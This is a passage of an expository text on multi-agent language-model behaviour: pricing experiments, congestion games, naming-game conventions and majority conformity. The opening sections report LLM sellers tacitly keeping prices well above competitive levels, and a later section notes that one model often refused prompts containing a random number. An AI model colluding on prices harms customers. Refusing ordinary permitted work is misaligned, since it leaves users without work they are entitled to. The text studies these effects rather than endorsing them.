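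| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **Two short-sighted** | About 0% |
| **Two patient, with unequal access to past prices** | 7% |
| **One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning** | 8% |
| **One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning** | 2% |
| **Two patient, using a larger and a smaller model** | 21% |

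Patience has the effect that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would suggest. Information matters because a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when to punish. The result of pairing a language model with a Q-learning program fits the evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose only if both competitors had adopted software. Keppo and colleagues suggest that programs of different kinds cannot interpret each other's price signals.

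Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle than two models of the same size. The number of sellers mattered more. Three patient sellers charged 36% above the competitive level, four charged 11% and five charged 3%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, but five sellers did not sustain cooperation.

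Lee studied markets of four sellers that used models from different companies: inexpensive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Having four sellers raised the possible gain from monopoly but also the temptation to undercut. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn 0.20. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and leave the others with 0.08 each. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

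When all four sellers used the same model, their profits depended heavily on which model it was. Claude sellers captured 79% of the monopoly gain, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. Customers of the GPT sellers did not benefit, however. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, and at those prices too many customers bought nothing.

On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model, although the one market with all four models was. Markets with Gemini sellers tended to be more collusive than expected from the models separately, because Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them high. Markets with Claude sellers tended to be less collusive than expected, because Claude started lower and followed its rivals' price cuts. Two GPT sellers were enough to prevent any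 market from settling.

These findings are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues. Differences in patience or information weaken a seller's reason or ability to cooperate, but two models from different companies can be given the same goal and price information. If one model tends to lead and the other to follow, that difference may even help them cooperate.

In mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but earned less than DeepSeek, which profited most, and Claude. Only GPT earned less than Gemini. The other models priced a few cents below Gemini and took some of its customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. A regulator that held the seller with the highest price responsible would often penalise the one that gained least, apart from GPT.

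## Congestion when many agents get the same information

Sellers that all see the same price history may benefit by keeping prices high together, but drivers who all see the same traffic report each want the road that the others avoid. The drivers are in a congestion game, in which an option gets worse for each user as more agents choose it. Self-interested drivers can get poor results even when they know exactly how long every route takes. Language-model agents have a further difficulty because copies of one model tend to react to the same message in the same way.

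### A new road that slows every driver

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a small network in which an extra road makes every journey take longer. The figures here come from *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, the 2005 English translation by Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, with his six units of traffic taken as six thousand cars.

Drivers travel from A to D through either B or C. The roads A–B and C–D are short but clog easily, and each takes 10 minutes for every thousand cars on it. The roads A–C and B–D are long but wide, and each takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute for every thousand cars on it. Half the drivers, 3,000, take each route, so every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

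The city then builds a road from B to C that takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every thousand cars. The first driver to go from A to B to C to D needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes. Others follow, and the traffic settles when two thousand cars use each of the three routes.

| Road | Cars before (thousands) | Minutes before | Cars after (thousands) | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A–B** | 3 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
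| **B–D** | 3 | 53 | 2 | 52 |
| **A–C** | 3 | 53 | 2 | 52 |
| **C–D** | 3 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| **B–C (new)** | – | – | 2 | 12 |
| **Whole journey** | | 83 | | 92 |

The old routes now take 40 + 52 = 92 minutes and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Nobody can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, yet every trip takes 9 minutes longer than before. If all the drivers ignored the new road, their trips would take 83 minutes again, but any one of them could then save 13 minutes by using it. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each person has a reason not to.

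According to *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020), the new road slows drivers only if there are between about 2,580 and 8,890 cars. With 2,000 cars, everyone takes the new road and journeys shorten from 61 minutes to 52. With 20,000, A–B and C–D are so full that nobody wants to use both, so the new road stays empty.

Tolls can restore the 83-minute journey. Nagurney and Nagurney give tolls worth 30 minutes on A–B and C–D and 3 minutes on A–C and B–D. Each toll equals the total delay that one more car causes the other cars on that road. With tolls counted as minutes, the new route totals 130 minutes and each old route 116, so drivers avoid the new route.

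Some cities have reported the paradox in reverse. Traffic improved when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, when Stuttgart closed a street it had recently added, and when Seoul shut one of its three main tunnels in 1999. Many of these reports come from newspapers. Nobody controlled how many people drove, so some drivers may have stayed at home.

### How much selfish routing can cost

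Braess's drivers take 11% longer than they need to. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total in any network where each road's delay is linear, of the form *ax* + *b* for traffic *x*.

Two parallel roads are enough to reach this limit. One always takes an hour, and the other takes *x* hours if a share *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and spends an hour driving. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes.

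The proof uses the difference between a driver's own travel time and the time the driver adds to the total. On a road with delay *ax* + *b*, where *x* is the amount of traffic, one more driver spends *ax* + *b* and delays the others by a total of *ax*, so total travel time rises by 2*ax* + *b*. Self-interested drivers ignore the delay they cause others. Let *C* be the total travel time at equilibrium.

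1. Remove half the traffic from every road. One more driver would now add 2*a*(*x*/2) + *b* = *ax* + *b*, which is exactly the road's travel time at equilibrium. All the routes in use took equally long at equilibrium and none was faster, so rearranging the remaining drivers could not lower their total.
2. These drivers' total is at least *C*/4, because there are half as many of them and each still needs at least half as long.
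3. Roads only get slower as they fill, so carrying the other half of the traffic adds at least the equilibrium travel time for each driver, or *C*/2 in all, however one arranges the routes.
4. Any arrangement of the full traffic therefore takes at least 3*C*/4, which means that *C* is at most 4/3 of the minimum.

The bound requires three assumptions. The first is that delay grows linearly with traffic. If the second road took *x*¹⁰ hours instead of *x*, it would stay fast until it was nearly full. Everyone would still take it and need an hour, but the best arrangement would average only 17 minutes. The ratio grows without limit as delays get steeper. The second assumption is that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. With a few drivers who each add significantly to the delay, the total delay at equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the minimum, even if delays are linear. The third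 is that traffic is at equilibrium, so the bound does not cover drivers who keep choosing a route that is worse for them.

### A forecast that defeats itself

To reach an equilibrium, drivers have to guess what other drivers will do. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, examined this kind of guesswork using the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each Thursday, 100 people decide independently whether to go, knowing only how many went in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people go, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays home otherwise.

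If everyone believes the same forecast, it will be wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

To simulate people who forecast in different ways, Arthur made up several dozen forecasting rules and gave each agent a random handful. One rule predicts the same attendance as last week, and another predicts 100 minus last week's attendance. If 35 people came last week, an agent using the first rule expects 35 and goes, while an agent using the second expects 65 and stays home. Each agent tracks how accurate its own rules have been and acts on the best one.

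Attendance went up and down but averaged 60, although no agent aimed for that. On average, about 60% of the rules in use predicted a quiet night and 40% a crowd, while the agents making each prediction kept changing. Arthur suggests why this balance holds. If 70% of the agents expected a crowd for some time, only 30 would come, rules that predict about 30 would gain a good record, and more agents would adopt them.

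The balance depends on agents having different rules. If all the rules predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. Arthur left his readers to consider the case where everyone has the same set of rules. Given the same records, the agents would all act on the same forecast, and the bar would be either full or empty.

### Fifty agents and two roads

Copies of one language model come close to that case. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents commute along either of two identical roads. Each agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. If *n* of the *N* commuters take a road, the journey takes

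20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes

With 25 agents on each road, everyone needs 60 minutes. If nearly everyone takes one road, it takes nearly 100.

The researchers assigned roads at random on the first day. After that, the agents chose their own roads and could not communicate with each other. In each prompt, the researchers described the roads, listed the agent's own choices and travel times over the past five days, and asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Some agents were also told that they disliked delays more than others did.

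The prompt ended with the day's traffic broadcast, which took one of four forms. One was empty, one gave yesterday's travel times for both roads, and one was a tip naming the less crowded road. The fourth gave the same tip with a warning that many drivers were likely to see it and switch, so the road might become congested. Ezaki and colleagues ran each version ten times for 60 days. In the table, the quieter road is the one that fewer agents had used the day before.

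| Broadcast | Agents choosing the quieter road | Agents on the busier road that day | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 96% | 98% | 96 minutes |
| **Yesterday's travel times** | 69% | 73% | 71 minutes |
| **Tip** | 54% | 63% | 64 minutes |
| **Tip and warning** | 4% | 96% | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, the agents swung back and forth between the two roads. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road on the second day. All of them switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. After that, nearly everybody switched every day. Broadcasting travel times reduced the swings, and broadcasting the tip brought the average journey close to 60.8 minutes, the average expected if each of the 50 agents chose a road by coin toss.

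The added warning lengthened the average journey by 27 to 32 minutes in all ten pairs of runs. The empty broadcast had made the crowd move, but the warning kept it on one road. The agents avoided the road named in the tip, so the predicted rush never came, and the next day's tip named the same road again. As in Arthur's bar, the agents' response made the forecast wrong, but here they did not adjust. Ezaki and colleagues continued these ten runs to day 100, and the pattern persisted in every one.

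Suppose 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other.

Crowded road: 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes

Quiet road: 20 + 80 × 3/50 = 24.8 minutes

Quiet road after one agent joins it: 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes

Any of the 47 agents on the crowded road could save almost 69 minutes by switching alone, so this state is not a Nash equilibrium, however long it lasts. Braess's drivers, by contrast, are stuck because none of them can do better by switching alone. An even split would be an equilibrium here, because an agent that switched roads would need 61.6 minutes instead of 60. With 47 agents on one road, the average journey is 91 minutes, about one and a half times the minimum. This exceeds the 4/3 limit, which applies only to equilibria.

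Experience did not improve the agents' choices. In groups of 20 that received the warning, agents that had just had a slow journey switched roads only 3% of the time, while agents that had reached the quiet road went back to the crowded one the next day. This is the reverse of win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy of repeating a choice after a good result and changing it after a bad one. In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

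The pattern ended on day 31, when travel times replaced the tip and warning. At least 96% of the agents immediately chose the quiet road, which moved the jam there. Over the following days the swings shrank, and the average journey fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

Average journeys were shortest when only some of the agents saw the warning. In groups of 20 where the rest saw travel times, the average journey took 71 minutes when no agents saw the warning, 65 when 5 did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of agents that see travel times choose the quieter road, compared with 4% of those that see the warning, so a group splits almost evenly between the two roads when about 30% of its agents see the warning.

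### Other models and human drivers

The warning had a smaller effect in the same direction on two other models. The share of agents that followed the tip fell from 26% to 13% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24% to 13% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Journeys lengthened by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, and none of these groups met the researchers' test for being stuck on one road.

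Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably fix the problem. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's average journey under the warning was 70 to 75 minutes, compared with about 92 in matching runs without reasoning. But at its default reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, got stuck even when it received only the tip, without the warning, and its journeys averaged 92 minutes. It seems to have thought of the warning's point on its own, since 88% of its stated reasons in one run mentioned other drivers, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini with the same tip.

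People did much better than the agents. Ezaki and colleagues had twelve groups of 20 people play 40 rounds and paid larger bonuses for shorter journeys. Journeys averaged 62 minutes whether people saw travel times or the tip and warning, about what they would average if each person chose a route by coin toss. In groups of the same size, GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

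However, the people had habits rather than choosing at random. Some usually took the quieter road and others usually avoided it, and they mostly kept to this from the first half of the game to the second. Among those who saw the warning, 11 of 120 people and 98 of 100 agents took the quieter road less than a tenth of the time. Opposite habits could cancel out and keep the roads balanced, but the experiment did not test whether they caused the balance.

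In another 24 groups, people shared the roads with GPT agents, and all of them saw the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People choosing the quieter road | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Group's average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 65% | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| **10** | 83% | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
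| **15** | 91% | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

With 15 agents and 5 people, the average journey was much shorter than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but the agents' journeys took nearly twice as long as the people's. The people could hardly have reduced the congestion any further. If all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the agents' journeys last 80 minutes and the people's last 40, so the average is 70.

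People adapted without knowing much about the agents. On average, they guessed that AI made up 63% of the players when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They seem to have learned simply by leaving slow roads and staying on fast ones, switching roads 73% of the time after a slow journey and 22% after a fast one. If real agents behaved like these, their users would have the longer journeys.

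These results come from a game with two identical roads, and the prompt's request to think about other drivers may have encouraged the agents to avoid the tip. The comparison between groups is also less reliable than it would have been with random assignment, because the researchers filled the groups with more people before the others.

### Correct news about a server

The warning's forecast was wrong because agents acted on it. A later study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), gave agents news that was true and useful. Each agent had one computing job to finish before a deadline, and in each round it could send the job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could finish six jobs a round and server B two. If a server received too many jobs, a lottery decided which ones went through.

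Shared information made agents move together even when both servers were working. In a preliminary test, 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose server A, which rejected ten of them. Those ten all switched to server B, which had been idle, and it rejected eight. The eight then all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again and the jobs finished sooner.

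In the main experiments A had broken down and recovered, but the official status report was out of date and still listed it as unavailable. The researchers set up a final round with nine jobs left and showed every agent a record of a request that A had just completed. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of finished jobs is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

Seven requests to A and two to B would finish eight jobs, the most possible. If all nine go to A, only six jobs finish and B does nothing. That is not an equilibrium, because any agent could switch from a six-in-nine chance of success at A to certain success at B.

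Ezaki and colleagues tested five models, each in 24 groups. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their requests to A and finished about six jobs per group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent more of its requests to the smaller one, and finished 4.9 jobs per group.

The record still helped Sol, which finished only 2.1 jobs without it. But about half of the Luna and Haiku agents were already trying A. This spread out their requests, and the record made little difference to how many jobs they finished.

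The agents did not know that nine of them remained, so they may not have realised that A would be too small. Telling them how many remained did not solve the problem. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another, but its average rate of choosing A did not change.

### Why identical agents need a source of difference

A language model has a probability of giving each possible answer to a prompt. Nine copies given the same prompt have the same probabilities, and each draws its answer separately. If the probability of choosing A is close to 100%, they all go to A without copying one another. The mistake is hard to see in any one agent, because A is working and has more room than B.

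Some randomness would help. If each agent chose A with a probability of 74%, a group would finish 7.4 jobs on average. That is the best average agents can achieve when they choose independently with the same probability. It falls short of eight because too many agents sometimes choose the same server by chance. To do better reliably, the agents need something that makes them choose differently from one another.

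Ezaki and colleagues added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The full set of prompts was the same in both cases, and only the grouping of the agents changed. The table gives the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
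| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol appears to have treated the number as a cue. In an earlier test it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose B two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. Agents with different numbers therefore split between A and B, but when they shared a number above 0.7, most of them could choose B together and leave A nearly idle. Sol's agents chose A about equally often in both cases, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the difference in crowding.

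The number barely helped Luna and didn't help Haiku, so a designer cannot count on a model to use it. Opus often refused to answer when its prompt contained a number. An explicit rule helped Haiku. When the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and all the others to use A, Sol and Haiku obeyed exactly and finished 7.46 jobs. A looser rule, which told agents with low numbers to use B and let the rest choose, raised Haiku's result from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the Luna agents who were free to choose also used B. Luna did no better with the full rule than with the looser one.

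Agents may react alike even when their personal circumstances differ. The agents on the two roads had different travel records and attitudes to delay, yet nearly all of them reacted to the warning in the same way. Once they were on the same road, their recent travel records also became alike.

Crowding onto one server is harmless if it has room for everyone. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with a second round before the deadline, Haiku's agents all chose A and lost nothing. When there is too little room, even a rule based on each agent's own random number leaves how many agents use each server to chance. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinator that sees all the waiting jobs and assigns them one by one, updating each server's remaining capacity after each assignment. They have not yet tested whether a language model would do this better than an ordinary scheduling program.

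## Conventions and opinions in groups of language models

Copies of a language model that react alike can crowd a single road or server, but in other situations agents need to react alike. For example, it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as they all use the same side. Groups of language models can settle on this kind of convention without anyone proposing it, and the group often favours one option even when its members show no preference individually.

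### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how a population comes to share a word. Agents meet in random pairs and can't see what the rest of the population is doing. In each pair, the speaker says a word it knows for some object, or invents one if it knows none. If the word is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it to its list. If the hearer already knows it, both agents forget every other word for that object.

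Here is one way the game could go with four agents. Each row shows the words they know after a meeting.

| Meeting | Word | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A speaks to B** | Q | Q | Q | – | – |
| **C speaks to D** | M | Q | Q | M | M |
| **B speaks to C** | Q | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| **A speaks to C** | Q | Q | Q | Q | M |
| **C speaks to D** | Q | Q | Q | Q | M, Q |
| **B speaks to D** | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q |

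After two meetings, Q and M are tied. Q gains an advantage only because B happens to speak to C next. If C had spoken to B instead, M would have gained the same advantage. Once everyone knows only Q, the population keeps it permanently.

### Language models that settle on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a game in which two agents each name a letter at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists the letters that it and its partners chose in its last five encounters, and gives it the goal of maximising its own points. The prompt mentions one other player but no wider population, so an agent has no reason to aim for a convention that everyone shares. The points are only numbers in the prompt, and the models are not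 trained on them.

If every agent uses the same letter, none can gain by switching, so agreement on any letter is a Nash equilibrium. Each of these equilibria also gives the group the highest possible total payoff. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, self-interest therefore doesn't conflict with the good of the group, and the only open question is which letter the group will use.

The main experiments used groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by about the 15th round, and groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds, and Llama 3 groups also agreed when they could choose any letter of the alphabet. Groups agreed even though agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score. Misreading the rules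 probably didn't cause this behavior, since the models answered most test questions about the game correctly.

### A group preference that comes from memory

If agents have no favourite letter, each letter should win equally often. To test this, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. They first had each model choose thousands of times with an empty memory, then ran 40 groups of each model.

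| Model | Lone agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference when tested alone, but with all three Llama models, groups nearly always chose M. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8% of the time. The order of the letters in the prompt cannot explain the preference, because the researchers shuffled the letters every time.

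The preference appears once agents have something to remember. After one encounter, Llama 3.1 nearly always repeats its letter if it matched its partner's, and switches to its partner's letter if it didn't. This treats Q and M almost equally, with an average 48.7% chance of choosing M. After two encounters, the model no longer does so. Each row of the next table compares an agent with its mirror image, whose memory is the same except that Q and M are swapped.

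| First two encounters | Chance of choosing M | Mirror image's chance of choosing Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Said Q and heard M, then said M and heard Q** | 54.9% | 15.2% |
| **Said Q and heard M, then matched on M** | 100% | 99.6% |
| **Matched on Q, then said Q and heard M** | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| **Matched on M twice** | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An unbiased agent would have the same figure in both columns, but every row favors M. Most of the difference comes from agents that have failed to match twice. The eight memories in the table are about equally common at this stage, so the average chance of choosing M is 56.3%. When two agents match on M, they remember the match and choose M again. Random pairing spreads a slight imbalance in how the model reads its memory until the whole group uses M.

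A test of one agent could reveal this bias, but only if the tester gave the agent the right memories. The bias would not show up in a test that started with an empty memory, the obvious place to start. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, also developed a preference between two random strings of characters, so instruction training is not the only source of such bias.

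Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offer a simpler explanation for the agreement. The naming game is well known, so the models may have seen it in their training data and be repeating its expected outcome. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model can recognise a game and still take the prompt literally. It also points out that the strength and direction of the group's preference differ between models. Familiarity with the game could explain why a group agrees at all, but it less obviously explains why the group agrees on M.

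### Larger groups are more predictable

Running thousands of language models at once is expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated large groups from recorded probabilities. For each of the 1,365 memories an agent could have, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words. The word pairs had social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

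Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that lone agents already had, or create one where there was none. Lone Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction of the effect also depended on the model. Lone Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

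The group's preference became stronger as the group grew. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the slight bias from the agents' memories decides it instead. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a larger group may behave differently from a trial with a few dozen agents. A few large groups, such as Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", never agreed on a word.

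Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, by which they mean a mismatch between the preferences of the group and those of its members. The term does not refer to whether either word would be good for people.

### Committed minorities

A convention can also change after everyone has adopted it. Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter. They then added a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

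| Model | Size of group | Needed to replace Q with M | Needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 24 | 11 | 16 |

Smaller minorities left the group divided, since the committed agents never gave up their letter. Groups' preferred letter was harder to dislodge, except with Claude, which had shown the weakest preference. Claude's threshold of 21% is close to the 25% found in an earlier experiment with people. A single agent out of 48 could convert a group of Llama 3 agents from Q to M, while converting Llama 2 agents from M to Q took 16 out of 24, a majority. These numbers are rough, because the researchers ran each test only three to ten times and most of the tests had a time limit.

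Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the Q convention without any committed agents. When everyone uses Q, an agent that switches to M loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so universal use of Q is a Nash equilibrium. Judging by the payoffs alone, the convention should have been stable. The agents stuck on the slower of two roads also did not behave as their payoffs would predict.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

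The points in the naming game give agents a reason to agree, but some groups of agents agree on an arbitrary choice without any reward. News reports in August 2026, such as Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), described such agents. The research behind these reports is De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which later appeared in *Science Advances* under a slightly different title.

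The agents start evenly split between two opinions, called "k" and "z". The program then picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory, goal or payoff, so the experiment tests imitation rather than self-interest. The researchers also swap the labels at random to cancel out any preference for one letter.

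Let *m* be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing the first opinion is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1] = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β*m*))

The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it always joins the larger side. The formula fitted every one of the ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

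Suppose 60% of a large group holds the first opinion, so that *m* is 0.2, and for simplicity let everyone choose at once. If β is 3, each agent chooses the first opinion with a probability of 77%, so the majority grows to roughly 77%, and then to 96% after another round. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the majority shrinks to 55% and then to about 52%. A small majority tends to grow when β is above 1 and fades when β is below 1.

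Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others, while heat knocks atoms out of line. A high β corresponds to a low temperature. When the magnet cools below a critical temperature, most atoms point the same way, although nothing favours up over down. The comparison is useful because physicists had already worked out how such a system behaves, but it does not mean that language models and atoms align for the same reason.

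A majority can grow without ever becoming unanimous. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent chooses the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of *N* agents therefore has about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which falls to one when β is half the natural logarithm of *N*. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Even large groups agree quickly when β is above the threshold, but when it is below, the time they need grows exponentially with their size, so in practice a large group never agrees.

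For most models, β also fell as the group grew. Combining the two trends gives a maximum group size for reliable agreement, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agreed in none.

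These limits do not seem to come from an inability to count. When De Marzo and colleagues asked for the most common letter in a nearly balanced list of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo follows majorities less strongly. The wording of the prompt does matter for some models, and two of five versions changed Llama 3's behaviour considerably.

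The researchers compare these limits on group size to Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. Models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge could agree in larger groups, much as primates with a relatively large neocortex live in larger groups. The comparison is loose, since people in a group know one another and the agents only read a list. The evidence at the top of the range is also thin, because the researchers timed agreement among 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents in only one run. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may have quite different limits.

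Group size has the opposite effect in the naming game, where larger groups usually still agree and their choice becomes more certain. This is probably because an agent in the naming game reads about five encounters regardless of group size, whereas De Marzo's agents read a list that grows with the group. Most models follow the majority less closely when the list is long.

The two options in this experiment were meaningless, but agents also follow majorities when one option is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two follow-up studies by De Marzo and other researchers. In one, models that always matched line lengths correctly on their own began to give wrong answers when told in the prompt that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more to groups of "scientists" or "judges" than to groups of "kids" or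 "chatbots".

The second study used opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 agents could keep an opinion for a long time that their members would not have chosen alone, because an early majority had happened to form around it. A few stubborn agents could also lead a group to such an opinion, and the others kept it after the researchers removed the stubborn ones.

### Personal leanings and neighbours' pressure

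Agents in real use will often have different instructions and hear from only some of the others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 such groups, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. In some groups, the agents chose between two answers to a maths problem, and each had seen the solution to a different problem. In others, they agreed or disagreed with a political statement, and each had a profile with its own background and political views. A network determined which agents were in contact and whether each pair was friendly or unfriendly. As in De Marzo's experiment, the agents received no payoff.

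In every round, each agent read the latest messages from its neighbours, gave its opinion and wrote a short message with one reason for it. El and colleagues then fitted a formula to the changes of opinion. For a political statement, let *F* be the number of friendly neighbours who agree with it minus the number who disagree, and let *U* be the same difference for unfriendly neighbours. The agent's own leaning is *g*, which is positive if its profile inclines it to agree. The probability that it agrees in the next round is

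1 / (1 + e^(−*h*)), where *h* = *g* + *aF* + *bU*

For GPT-4o mini and political statements, the fitted weights were *a* = 3.00 and *b* = −0.47. Each friendly neighbour who agrees multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^3, or about 20, and each one who disagrees divides them by 20. An unfriendly neighbour who agrees lowers the odds far less, multiplying them by 0.63.

Take an agent with a leaning of −1, which would agree only 27% of the time if it heard from nobody. Two of its three friendly neighbours agree with the statement, as do both of its unfriendly ones, so *F* is 1 and *U* is 2:

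*h* = −1 + 3.00 × 1 − 0.47 × 2 = 1.06

The probability of agreeing is now 74%. If one of the two friendly neighbours then switches its opinion, *F* becomes −1, *h* falls to −4.94 and the probability drops below 1%.

The weights help explain why many groups moved towards consensus. Two opposing camps can last if unfriendly neighbours push agents away about as strongly as friendly ones attract them. In these experiments the push was weak or absent. Across four models and both kinds of question, the weight for friendly neighbours, *a*, was between 0.99 and 3.03, while the weight for unfriendly neighbours, *b*, was negative in only two of the eight cases. In the other six, even unfriendly neighbours were slightly persuasive.

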